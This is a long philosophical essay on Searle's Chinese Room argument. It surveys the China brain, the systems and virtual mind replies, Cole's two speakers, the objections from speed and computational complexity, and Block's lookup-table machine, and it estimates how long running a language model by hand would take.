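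Block's 1978 article begins with a human-looking body that has a crowd of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man is responsible for one line of a machine table. For example, when the card says G and a certain light comes on, one man presses a certain button and changes the card to M. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, about a billion at the time, who work as a brain for one hour. Two-way radios connect them to each other and to the body, and satellites display the current state to everyone.

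Block questioned whether such a system could have *experiences*, such as pain. He called this doubt "prima facie", meaning it holds only until someone finds a reason to dismiss it, and he warned that such intuitions are unreliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also one of the first to make the systems reply to Searle. These positions are compatible, since a system might understand Chinese without feeling anything.

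A billion people may be far too few to model a mind. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that an adequate model would need at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> people. Nobody can picture a group that large, let alone judge whether it feels pain.

The number is so large because Block gives each person one line of the table, and the table needs separate lines for every state of the whole system. A set of 100 million on-off switches has about 10<sup>30,000,000</sup> possible states, but one person could record any of those states by making 100 million marks on paper. One person with enough paper can therefore do a job that would take an unimaginable number of people if each knew only one line.

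Block also has a story that supports the opposite conclusion. Tiny people, far smaller than electrons, build and fly spaceships that behave exactly like the particles of ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, and after a few years of eating and breathing this matter, your body consists mostly of spaceships. Block thinks that you would still think and feel pain. If so, a thing can have a mind even though its parts have minds of their own and know nothing about its thoughts, and you could still understand English even if none of the pilots did.

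In Searle's Chinese gym, English speakers do the work of the nodes and connections in a neural network. Copeland adds that the players hand each other green tokens for signals that tend to switch a node on and red tokens for signals that tend to switch it off, while a trainer shouts changes to their lists of how many tokens to give each player. Searle says that nobody in the gym knows any Chinese and that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

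The Churchlands had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that none of its members have, as a brain does. Searle admitted that this was possible, so he did not think the players' ignorance settled the matter, but he wrote that "it has nothing to do with computation". To show this, he went back to the man in the room, who can carry out the same computation by himself and doesn't understand Chinese. The gym therefore adds nothing to the original argument, and Copeland's objection applies again.

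Copeland finds a second gap in the gym argument. The players and their tokens only simulate a network, so even if they don't understand Chinese, the real network might. Inferring that it doesn't would be like inferring that real rainstorms leave everyone dry because Searle's simulated one does.

Copeland's one exception is that if understanding is purely a matter of computation, an exact enough simulation of something that understands will understand too. But he doubts that people with pockets full of tokens could simulate a million billion connections exactly. If someone stipulates that they could, he no longer trusts anyone's intuitions about what such a crowd would understand.

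The crowd and the lone man are also connected by a series of intermediate cases. In a thought experiment by Chalmers, which Restrepo discusses, millions of demons do the work of a brain, and none of them understands English. The demons gradually take over each other's jobs until a single demon does everything, and it apparently doesn't understand English either.

Restrepo replies that the same reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes a person bald. He is right that the series doesn't prove that the last demon fails to understand. But the computation stays the same as the number of demons falls. If computation alone decides whether the *system* understands English, then the system must understand it either at every stage or at none, whatever the demons know.

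## Could the simulated program have a mind separate from the person's?

If something in the room understands Chinese, it might be the machine that the man is simulating, rather than the man himself or the whole system of man, rules and paper. Several of Searle's critics think that a running program could have a mind separate from that of the person running it.

### Two computations at once

A person working from a universal machine's table carries out two computations at once. One is the general job of following whatever rules are on the tape, and the other is the particular job those rules describe. Yee argues in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing* that people often confuse the two when they ask whether "the computer" understands something.

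Yee compares a pocket calculator that can only add with a general-purpose computer running a program that describes the calculator. Removing the calculator's "program" would mean taking the calculator apart, whereas the computer would still be the same computer if its calculator program were replaced with a chess program. Yee even says that the computer cannot add, because it can only follow rules and so bring other machines into being.

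The two computations can be very different. For example, a person could use a universal machine's table to simulate the machine that adds one to a binary number, starting from 1011.

| | Host machine | Simulated machine |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the string of rules, and 1011 | 1011 |
| Marks it handles | letters, semicolons and digits | 0, 1 and blank |
| A typical step | comparing or copying one letter | changing a digit and moving left |
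| Number of steps | far more than 3 | 3 |

The simulated program can also produce a wrong sum even though the person follows every rule correctly. If whoever wrote the string of rules left out one C, the second rule might make the machine write a 0 instead of a 1. The person would then end up with 1000 (eight) instead of 1100 (twelve).

The same is true of a chess program. It can be about to lose while the person running it is in no trouble and may never have heard of chess. If it records its lost games and avoids the openings it used in them, it will get better at chess over the years, while the person keeps following the same 22 lines on the same postcard.

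But some events affect both the host and the simulated machine. If the person stops for lunch, the chess program stops too, and a fire that destroys the paper ends both computations. So the example shows that many properties belong to the simulated machine alone, but it doesn't prove that understanding could be one of them. It does mean that we can't assume the host and the simulated machine are alike in whether they understand.

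Yee considers a simulated machine, which programmers call a "virtual machine", as real as its host, because each computation correctly describes what the same physical system is doing. In Yee's view, this justifies half of the systems reply. The room contains two computations, so the simulated one might understand Chinese even if the other doesn't. To establish the other half, that something in the room *does* understand Chinese, someone would have to trust the Turing test or know that the program does what a Chinese speaker's brain does.

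Yee also makes a more doubtful claim, that a machine built for one purpose might handle symbols in a way that its simulation would not reproduce. Suppose such a machine reads the symbol for "horse". Before it moves to its next state, its parts might connect the symbol with stored information, such as the fact that horses are bigger than bread boxes. The universal machine would receive a table containing only the outcome of this process, so it would look up the outcome without making the connection.

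A Turing machine is defined entirely by its table. If its information about horses is in the table or on the tape, then that information is also in the simulation, and the person with pencil and paper is using it. If the information exists only in the machine's physical parts, then whatever it contributes to understanding comes from how someone built the machine and not from its program, which would support Searle's argument.

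### The virtual mind reply

The *virtual mind reply* accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and doesn't claim that the whole system does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders think that strong AI should claim only that a running computer *creates* understanding of Chinese. The understanding would belong to a new mind that the program brings about. Similarly, a character in a video game may be brave or stupid although the console is neither.

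This differs from the systems reply in what it identifies as the mind. If the man quits for good, he, the rule book and the paper will still exist, but the program will no longer be running. In *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, Rapaport uses the computer science term *process* for a running program. A program without a process is only text. He borrows a textbook's comparison of a process to a live animal and a program to a dead one. He argues that if anything understands Chinese, it is the process.

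The reply also avoids Searle's answer to the systems reply. Searle has the man memorise the rules in an attempt to make him the whole system, but defenders of this reply don't claim that the whole system understands Chinese.

Marvin Minsky suggested a version of the reply when Searle's article first appeared. He imagined a mind split into two parts, one of which does only the routine work that keeps the other going. Minsky expected each part to have its own experiences, perhaps on different time scales, so he wasn't surprised that the part doing the routine work knew no Chinese.

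Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, who also replied to Searle in 1980, set a higher standard for understanding. They pointed out that if someone told the man in a Chinese note that his house was on fire, he wouldn't run home. They argued that a process amounts to understanding only if it is connected in the right way to beliefs, motives and decisions. They agreed with Searle that no existing program understood anything, but they thought a program could also supply the missing motives and beliefs, without a particular kind of body. The mind that understood Chinese would then have its own motives, which wouldn't include the man's concern for his house.

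Tim Maudlin rejected both strong AI and Searle's argument against it. In a 1989 paper, he described Olympia, an imaginary Turing machine made of water buckets, and argued mainly that running a program is not enough for conscious experience. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning two separate minds in one physical system.

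John Haugeland argued in 2002 that the man's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant because he only carries out the program's steps. Searle asks what it would be like to implement another mind, but the theory he attacks is about the mind being implemented. David Chalmers similarly called the man a "demon" who merely makes the right causes and effects happen. In his view, the man's experiences depend on how his brain is organised, while a second set of experiences depends on how the program is organised, and the two are quite different.

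In an email discussion that Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis described the two minds as stacked rather than side by side. In his view, if Searle memorises the program, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which in turn produces the Chinese speaker's mind by doing the work that neurons normally do. Perlis imagined Searle carefully moving his mouth to make sounds that meant nothing to him. The Chinese speaker would know that the sounds were words but would be unaware of the effort of making them.

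Such stacks are common in computing. Rapaport describes a language program called CASSIE, which his research group at Buffalo wrote in SNePS, a system itself written in the programming language Lisp. One of the group's computers could run Lisp directly, while another needed it translated into C and then into machine code. Anyone who wants to know why CASSIE gave a certain answer would do better to read the SNePS program than the machine code. This is a good reason to describe what CASSIE does at the higher level, but it doesn't show that there is a mind at that level.

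### Cole's two speakers

The philosopher David Cole gave the most detailed arguments that any understanding in the room would belong to someone other than the man. He began with questions that people outside the room could ask in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" They could ask these because Searle meant his conclusion to cover programs that could pass any test of conversation, not just Schank's programs, which could answer only a few questions about other people's visits to restaurants.

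The answers in Chinese might describe a short woman from Chengdu who had noodles for breakfast, even if the man running the program is a tall Californian who had toast. His height, breakfast and opinions don't affect the answers, and neither does his personality, apart from the industriousness that keeps him working. Cole concluded that *if* running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the man is not the one who understands.

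He also pointed out that if Searle lost his job in the room, someone else could take over and the conversation could continue. Each worker could use Turing's notes to pick up where the last one stopped. The change of worker wouldn't alter the persona, a woman from Chengdu who had noodles for breakfast.

Cole then imagined a program that answers in Chinese and in Korean. The two sets of answers express different memories and beliefs, and the Chinese speaker denies knowing any Korean. Rapaport, who calls this the "Kornese" room, sets out the argument formally. In words, it is roughly this:

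1. The Chinese speaker and the Korean speaker are two different people.
2. Neither has a better claim than the other to be the man, so either both are the man or neither is.
3. If both were the man, they would be the same person.
4. Therefore neither of them is the man.

Rapaport accepts that Cole's conclusion follows from his premises, but objects that Cole asks whether the man *is* the Chinese speaker, when in fact the man implements the speaker. One man can implement two distinct speakers, much as one actor can play two parts. This doesn't refute Cole's conclusion, but it means that the man might also understand Chinese, because he implements someone who does.

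Rapaport thinks the man could understand Chinese without understanding that he does. His example is a student who follows a Turing machine's table without knowing that it finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Suppose her rules have the effect of subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. From 18 and 12 she gets 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. She has found the greatest common divisor even though she doesn't know what one is.

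But someone can find a greatest common divisor just by producing the right number. Understanding a language normally makes more of a difference to the person who understands it. A man who understood the Chinese note about the fire, for example, would go home. Rapaport also mentions a Korean scholar who reads Shakespeare's plays in translation without knowing that Shakespeare wrote them. The scholar is missing only that fact and can still discuss Hamlet's motives, whereas the man in the room can't discuss the hamburger story in any language he knows. Cole's view, that the understanding would be somebody else's, fits these facts better.

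Neither philosopher's argument shows that there is any understanding in the room. Cole's first step treats the answers as evidence of two people, but a novelist can write letters as two characters who know different things without creating two minds. The man in the room doesn't make up the answers, but the programmers could have written them all in advance. In that case, the Chinese and Korean speakers would only be characters.

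Rapaport discusses a similar worry about actors. An actor playing Hamlet only pretends to kill Polonius, but he really does talk to the actor playing Polonius. Searle's opponents believe that understanding, like talking, can be real even when it is part of a performance, but the example of the Korean speaker gives them no new evidence for this.

### Where the judgement "I do not understand" comes from

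zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, an essay on the blogging site Substack, asks which of the two systems decides that nothing in the room understands Chinese. To find out, zinbiel gives the room two slots, one for Chinese and one for English. After a conversation in Chinese about hamburgers, someone posts the English question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The man reads it, thinks about it and writes that he has no idea, though he suspects that it was in Chinese. Someone who traced the causes of this answer would find them all in the man's head. He didn't look up a single rule.

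Someone then passes the same question through the Chinese slot. This time the man works through the rule book, using several warehouses of paper, and eventually hands out the Chinese for "Of course I know."

Searle's readers imagine being the man, rather than judging from the messages passed through the slots, and notice that they wouldn't understand Chinese. Zinbiel argues that they reach this judgement with their own brains, in sympathy with the man's brain, and that the Chinese program plays no part in it. The man doesn't depend on the program when he considers what he understands, though he seems to see everything in it because it depends on him for every step. Zinbiel compares the man's position to that of someone reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

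Suppose the man has a brain injury that makes him forget each rule as soon as he has followed it. As long as he follows the rules, the Chinese answers will be the same, but few people would trust his opinion of what the program understands. A healthy man's opinion would be only somewhat more reliable, because he too would forget nearly all of a calculation that takes centuries.

The man would say he doesn't understand Chinese whether or not the simulated machine did, so his ignorance isn't evidence against a mind in that machine. His ability to run any program isn't evidence for one either, because he would have that ability even if no program had a mind. Most of the programs he could run, such as one that adds 1 to a number, obviously don't have minds.

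The answer "Of course I know" doesn't settle whether the program has a mind, since a program could contain that sentence as a ready-made reply. Zinbiel accepts that the program's design matters as well as its answers, and finds the name "virtual mind" unfortunate because it presupposes that the program has a mind.

The man might also learn something relevant by studying the program. Zinbiel notes that stepping through a simple one could reveal that it treats "The cat sat on the mat" no differently from "The bork sat on the zork." That would be a good reason to doubt that the program understood the sentence. But the evidence would come from what the man learned about the program, not from his ignorance of Chinese. If he can't make sense of the program, he hasn't learned whether it understands.

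### Objections to a second mind

Searle's claim that a subsystem in the man would know only which squiggle follows which squoggle works no better against the virtual mind reply. A person simulating a chess program also knows only which mark follows which, but the program's record of the game still distinguishes a threatened queen from a safe one. Searle could answer that this record has no meaning for the program, but he would then be relying on his general principle about syntax and semantics rather than on the man's experience.

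Penrose objected to the idea of a second mind in 2002. He imagined a room expanded to the size of India, with the people of India doing the processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as finding it very implausible that there could be "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person carrying out the steps.

The simulated machine has a body of sorts, consisting of the paper, the pencil and whoever does the writing, and it would stop without them, so calling it "disembodied" is not quite fair. A simulated machine's condition also normally has no effect on its host's consciousness. For example, the person running the chess program feels no alarm when the program is about to lose its queen.

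Penrose might say that alarm and understanding differ from a chess position because they are conscious. But nobody knows whether a conscious mind could run on another without the second noticing. Cole had earlier imagined a case much like Block's story of the tiny spaceship pilots, in which each of Cole's own neurons is conscious. If the neurons thought only in Chinese, they would be wrong to conclude that nobody in his head understood English.

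Harnad objected to the reply for a different reason. In his exchange with Perlis, he said that a "virtual mind" is only a system of symbols that people can interpret *as if* it had a mind. In his view, people who read the Chinese answers as conversation forget that they supplied the meaning themselves. He even denied that a chess program plays chess, because chess requires a player and "there is nobody home" in the program.

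Harnad recommended putting any such program into a code that nobody can read, so that its symbols look like meaningless squiggles, and treating them as meaningful again only to the extent that the system has the right connections to things in the world. This is a sensible precaution against attributing a mind to a program just because its answers are fluent. But a record of the electrical signals in Harnad's own brain would look just as meaningless to someone without the key, so meaningless-looking symbols can't show that the system has no mind.

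Harnad also asked whether a virtual mind in him would understand mathematics that he did by rote without understanding. A defender of the virtual mind reply can say no, because no one expects a recipe for long division to have a mind, any more than a program that adds 1 to a number.

Hayes and colleagues record a long debate between Perlis and Harnad over whether Searle's reasoning is circular. In Harnad's version, Searle's argument depends on two claims: that Searle would not understand Chinese while running the program, and that no one and nothing else in him would understand it either. Perlis accepts the first claim but asks for the reason behind the second. The theory under attack is that a mind arises at a higher level, so simply denying that there is one amounts to denying the theory.

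Harnad replied that Searle had not offered a proof. A second mind might exist, just as a stone might understand Chinese, but it is reasonable to deny both. Perlis admitted that the theory might be implausible and insisted only that Searle hadn't refuted it.

Perlis has the stronger argument in this exchange. Harnad can reasonably find a second mind implausible, but he could have done so before anyone thought of the Chinese Room. The story adds the man's honest report that he doesn't understand Chinese, which supports only the first "no". Like the modest form of the systems reply, Perlis's answer gives no reason to believe in strong AI, and he said he knew of nobody who had proved the theory.

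Patrick Hayes, another participant and critic of Searle, made an objection like Fodor's, that the man only chooses to follow the rules and so isn't really running the program. He compared the man to a programmer who works through code with pencil and paper to find a mistake, muttering "x becomes 17". If Hayes is right, there is no simulated machine in the room to have a mind.

Ned Block answered that deciding to obey the rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. Hayes had stressed that the man could take a nap whenever he liked, but Perlis pointed out that a computer can also suspend one program and switch to something else. Hayes conceded that his idea of what counts as running a program was not yet exact.

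### Kaernbach's experiment

Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply on real people and reported a negative result in 2005, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Kaernbach's participants learned the rules of a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which adding or multiplying any two gives another number in the set. With the numbers 0 to 4, for example, addition wraps around as on a clock, so 3 + 4 is 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants learned only that combining one letter with another gives a third. They first looked up the rules in a table, like the man in Searle's room, and later worked from memory, like the man in Searle's other version who memorizes the rules and works outdoors.

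The participants who didn't know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning. Kaernbach looked for hidden knowledge by comparing their reaction times with those of people who did know. If the first group unconsciously grasped the arithmetic, the same problems might be quick or slow for both groups. The two patterns were quite similar, but Kaernbach attributed this to how much the participants had to keep in memory and to the way one response prepares the next. These factors would also affect someone who knew only the letters, and he found no sign of hidden knowledge.

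The result supports Searle's assumption that people can follow rules for symbols, even from memory, without learning what the symbols mean. It has much less bearing on the virtual mind reply, whose defenders already accept that assumption. Kaernbach looked for understanding in the participants, but those defenders attribute it to a different mind. The rules were also too simple for anyone to expect them to produce a mind. If he had found hidden knowledge, the most likely explanation would have been that some participants had partly worked out the arithmetic themselves.

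A better test would need a program that might plausibly have a mind and an experimenter who questions the simulated speaker instead of the person carrying out the program. But the speaker's answers would be more Chinese writing from the room, and Searle assumed from the start that those answers would be perfect.

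## Does it matter how long the work would take by hand?

The definition of Turing completeness sets no limit on time or memory, so the man in the room may use as much time and paper as he likes. He would need a great deal of both to run a program that can hold a conversation.

### Half a million years for one answer

A language model is the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Several companies have published small ones with about 7 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. The model writes one word-piece at a time, either a short word or part of a longer one. For each word-piece, it multiplies nearly every parameter by another number and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or about 14 billion operations per word-piece.

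If the man takes ten seconds over each operation and never rests, the 14 billion operations for one word-piece take him about 4,400 years. He has to process the word-pieces of the question as well as those of the answer, so a question of 20 word-pieces and an answer of 100 would take more than half a million years, even if he kept all his notes and never repeated a step.

The parameters alone fill 14 million pages, at 500 numbers to a page. He has to work through every page for each word-piece, and each page takes him almost three hours.

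These assumptions mostly favour the man. Few people can multiply two numbers of several digits in ten seconds, and at a minute per operation he would need about 27,000 years per word-piece. The count also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the conversation. But some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word-piece, which would save him time.

A chip that performs 10 trillion operations per second, a hundred trillion times as fast as the man, could do the arithmetic for one word-piece in about a thousandth of a second. But even by hand, the work doesn't have to be slow. If a billion people shared it equally and lost no time passing notes, each would do 14 operations, and they would finish a word-piece in two minutes and 20 seconds.

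### The luminous room

Most people who hear Searle's story probably picture a man with a thick book who answers a few questions in an afternoon. The time the work would really take hardly affects the judgement that the *man* would not understand Chinese. After 4,400 years of multiplication, he would be no closer to knowing which symbol means "hamburger". But Searle also needs the judgement that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, and people make that judgement while picturing a scene that is nothing like the work involved.

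Churchland and Churchland illustrate the danger with an argument about light. In 1864, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagine a critic of the time who answers him as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not luminance and are not enough to produce it.
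4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light.

To support the third step, the critic describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this creates electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black.

Maxwell could point out that the man is waving the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The critic would reply that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything light needs according to Maxwell's theory. Maxwell could then correctly insist that the room is full of a kind of light too feeble for human eyes, but his audience would laugh at him.

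At one wave per second, the waves would be about 300,000 kilometres long, while those of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The critic wrongly assumed that he would see the light if it were there. Searle's readers may similarly be assuming that they would recognize understanding in a process that takes half a million years to answer a question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks speed is the main issue. In his view, Searle has slowed the computation so much that people no longer think of it as understanding, because understanding is normally much faster.

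The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they conclude that his story shows nothing either way and that only research can settle what understanding consists of. They add that intelligent people have often been wrong about what is possible. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, could not make sense of the idea that sound is only waves in the air.

The comparison with light has a weakness, though. Physicists could test Maxwell's theory by measuring whether light and electromagnetic waves had the same properties. People haven't agreed on what the properties of understanding are, so it is much less clear what researchers would measure.

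### Searle's reply about speed

The Churchlands report that Searle considers speed strictly irrelevant, because a slow thinker would still be a thinker. If the rules depend only on the shapes of symbols, following them faster doesn't reveal what the symbols mean.

In his 1990 article, Searle also rejects the comparison with light. He argues that electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can discover, but symbols as such have no physical powers except to cause the program's next step when a machine is running. If the Churchlands mean the program as an abstract pattern, he says, it has no effects like those of a magnet. If they mean the physics of the machine that runs it, the comparison works, but it no longer helps strong AI, which says that the physics of the machine doesn't matter.

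Searle is right that supporters of strong AI can't appeal to speed. The man runs the same program as a fast computer, so they have to say that the slow room understands too, just as Maxwell had to say that the dark room was full of waves.

A billion people sharing the work would finish it sooner than one person. If speed produced understanding, hiring more people could therefore create it, even though the calculation would be the same and none of them would learn any Chinese.

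But Searle's reply doesn't address the worry about intuition. Even if speed doesn't produce understanding, extreme slowness probably makes people bad at judging whether understanding is there, which is all the Churchlands' objection requires. Someone who chatted with the room at normal speed might find it hard to believe that nothing in there understood a word. That wouldn't prove that something did, since fluent answers easily fool people, but it suggests that people's confidence that the room doesn't understand depends partly on how slowly it works in the story.

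### Dennett on fast thinking

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave speed a larger role. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he wrote that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans tied together with string and a million times slower than the other. They compute the same function, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett says we may therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one a mind. He compares people who say that only the program matters to someone who defends a missile shield because its software is correct, though it runs a thousand times too slowly to hit a missile.

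Dennett thinks a mind's speed matters only in comparison with its surroundings. If everything else happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He doesn't think that some mysterious new property appears above a certain speed.

Dennett also suggested that only living tissue might be fast enough to match the brain. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At ten seconds per operation, the man in the room would need more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of brain activity. Dennett said he would bet that any robot as quick and clever as C-3PO in *Star Wars* had a living brain controlling it. Chatbots running on ordinary electronic chips can now keep up a conversation, which is at least part of what C-3PO does.

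Searle wrote to Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". He thought a robot could get around in the world perfectly well without having a mind. Tim Maudlin, who disagreed with Searle about much else, also rejected Dennett's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than people, we would learn nothing about whether people understand their own languages.

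Dennett's view is more plausible for practical intelligence than for understanding. Suppose a woman is reading a letter in Chinese when everything around her starts moving a million times faster. She could no longer cross a road or hold a conversation. By Dennett's standard she would have lost her practical intelligence, but she would still understand the letter.

### A book of ready-made answers

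*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives two reasons for calling the Chinese Room impossible. One is that people outside would notice if the answers came too slowly or too quickly, so they would never mistake the man for a Chinese speaker. They would notice an answer that took half a million years, but this only shows that the room would fail a test with a time limit.

Searle modelled his rule book on programs like SAM, which used a script to work out what had happened in a story. Many people instead imagine the book as a table of questions and answers, which would grow far too fast for anyone to use. The difference matters because a table would make the man's work very quick. He would only have to find the right entry and copy it out.

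The best-known machine of this kind is in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block considers a test in which a judge types messages to a machine for an hour. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. They might base the machine's replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

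The machine then works as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence.
4. The machine finds every listed conversation that begins with these three sentences, picks one, and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine would give sensible answers to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant only to people who don't know his method.

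Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on what they are. Ben-Yami, who imagined asking the room for the time, disagrees. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, counts against its being intelligent. For example, a machine using a list written last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block replies that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for 25 years.

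Block wants a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, so his machine only needs to be possible in principle. Nobody could build it. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> possible conversations of 100 words. The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

The next table uses the same method for other lengths. Most strings of words are nonsense, so the last column assumes that only ten words would make sense at each point.

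| Length of conversation | Choosing from 10,000 words each time | Choosing from 10 words each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 10<sup>20</sup> | 100,000 |
| 20 words | 10<sup>80</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 100 words | 10<sup>400</sup> | 10<sup>100</sup> |

Even in the last column, a complete list of 100-word conversations would have more entries than there are atoms. The list grows exponentially because each extra word multiplies the number of entries. A language model's parameters fill the same 14 million pages however long the conversation is. So if the man in the room has a book that could really exist and that lets him answer whatever people ask, the book can't be a lookup table.

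### Questions about sums

Choi also has an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the universe. People outside the room can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book can't list all the answers. The book must therefore contain a method for adding, which will give correct answers even to questions its writers never considered.

The argument is valid for a room that can answer *every* such question, but no Chinese speaker can do that either. If the numbers were long enough, a speaker would die before hearing the end of the question. A real test has a time limit, so only finitely many questions are possible, and a finite table could answer them all. But that table would still be far too big. A child with a pencil can add any two 20-digit numbers, while a table would need about 10<sup>40</sup> entries to cover every pair.

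Choi then says that a system *memorizes* if it needs a longer description to give more answers, and *knows* if a description of fixed length lets it give an unlimited number of different answers. By these definitions, a table of sums counts only as memorizing, while the school method of addition counts as knowing.

This distinction is useful, but it sets a low bar for knowing. The three-line table that adds one to a binary number works for numbers of any length, so by Choi's definition it knows how to add one. A person can follow that table without realizing it has anything to do with numbers. Choi's argument shows that the rule book must contain general methods, but not that following them involves understanding what they are about.

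### Levesque's Summation Room

The computer scientist Hector Levesque used addition to attack Searle's argument more directly. Searle had claimed that a man could memorize the whole book and still not understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque replies that this depends on the book. If it were a Chinese textbook with English translations, the man would learn Chinese by memorizing it. Levesque argues that every book that would let the man answer questions in Chinese as a speaker would must also teach him Chinese.

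Nobody knew what a rulebook for Chinese conversation would look like, so he used a simpler task, addition. A man who can't add sits in a "Summation Room". People hand him lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back the totals.

Levesque first gives the man a book for adding twenty ten-digit numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. He uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and continues until he reaches the total. At ten seconds per number, he would finish in a little over three minutes. He wouldn't be adding, just as Searle says. But the book would have 10<sup>200</sup> entries, so it can't exist.

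The second book is a pamphlet with a small table of the sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, and rules for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Following Levesque's instructions takes 600 look-ups in the table, or an hour and 40 minutes at ten seconds each. He says that someone who memorizes this book has learned to add.

Levesque also considers a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which would take 10<sup>20</sup> entries, about the limit of what he thought anyone could build. A man who used it to add up a list, one number at a time, would still be adding, because he would only be using unusually large "digits". But if he only had to add two ten-digit numbers, he could look up the answer in one step, and Levesque would not call that adding. He cares whether the method would extend to longer lists, and the pamphlet's method does.

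He concludes that since nobody can fake a task as simple as adding twenty numbers, it is ludicrous to think anyone could fake an unlimited conversation in Chinese.

Levesque makes a good case that a table can't do the job, but his conclusion about Chinese goes too far. He admits that the man with the pamphlet may not realize he is adding. The man may never have heard of addition, and other symbols could replace the digits, like the Ks and Vs that stood for 1 and 0. Levesque still says the man knows *how* to add, which is reasonable because knowing how to add requires little more than a reliable method for getting the right totals.

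If the man in Searle's room memorized a compact book for Chinese, he would likewise have a reliable method for producing Chinese answers. Searle never denied this, but he did deny that the man would know what the answers meant, which a Chinese speaker would know. The addition example can't settle whether a compact book would also teach him what they mean, because Levesque deliberately chose a skill that people can have without knowing what it is for.

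### Aaronson on the cost of an answer

*Computational complexity* is how the number of steps or the amount of storage a task needs grows with the task's size. Computer scientists particularly distinguish exponential growth from *polynomial* growth, which is no faster than some fixed power of the size. Long multiplication is polynomial. Doubling the length of both numbers roughly quadruples the work.

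The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that this difference belongs in the debate about minds. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) starts from a table like Block's. Aaronson assumes that two people would never exchange more than 10<sup>20</sup> bits (zeros and ones) before one of them decided that the other was conscious. The table for such conversations is finite, so a Turing machine with unlimited resources could use it to pass as a person. Anyone who says that no computer could ever do so therefore has to argue that it would need too much time or memory.

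Aaronson describes how critics have used the same idea against Searle. They say his story encourages people to imagine a very simple program, something like a giant table. They agree that the table wouldn't understand anything, but think this is irrelevant because such a table could never exist. A program small and fast enough to exist would need ways to represent concepts, learn and reason, all of which we expect to find in a mind. Otherwise, nobody could explain how it did so much with so little memory and time.

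He finds this reply "extremely interesting" but doesn't endorse it. A table and a compact program could give exactly the same answers, and if the reply were correct, the program would be conscious *because* it was compact. He is reluctant to take a position on something so weighty.

His caution seems right. The reply gives good reason to believe that a conversation program has a complicated internal structure, and that the man's book keeps track of things like who ordered the hamburger and whether he ate it. Searle could accept all of this and say that the structure consists of more symbols. Compactness rules out the simplest way of faking a conversation, which is to copy out answers that someone else has thought of, but it doesn't rule out every other way of answering without understanding.

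Elsewhere in the essay, Aaronson gives a reason to think that knowing something depends partly on how much computation it takes. When people ask "Do you know Spanish?", they want to know whether you have a method for answering a wide range of questions, and he suggests adding "in a reasonable amount of time". In an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but far fewer can quickly say which two numbers multiply to give 1,591. The fact is the same, but people know it in one form and not the other because one calculation is easier.

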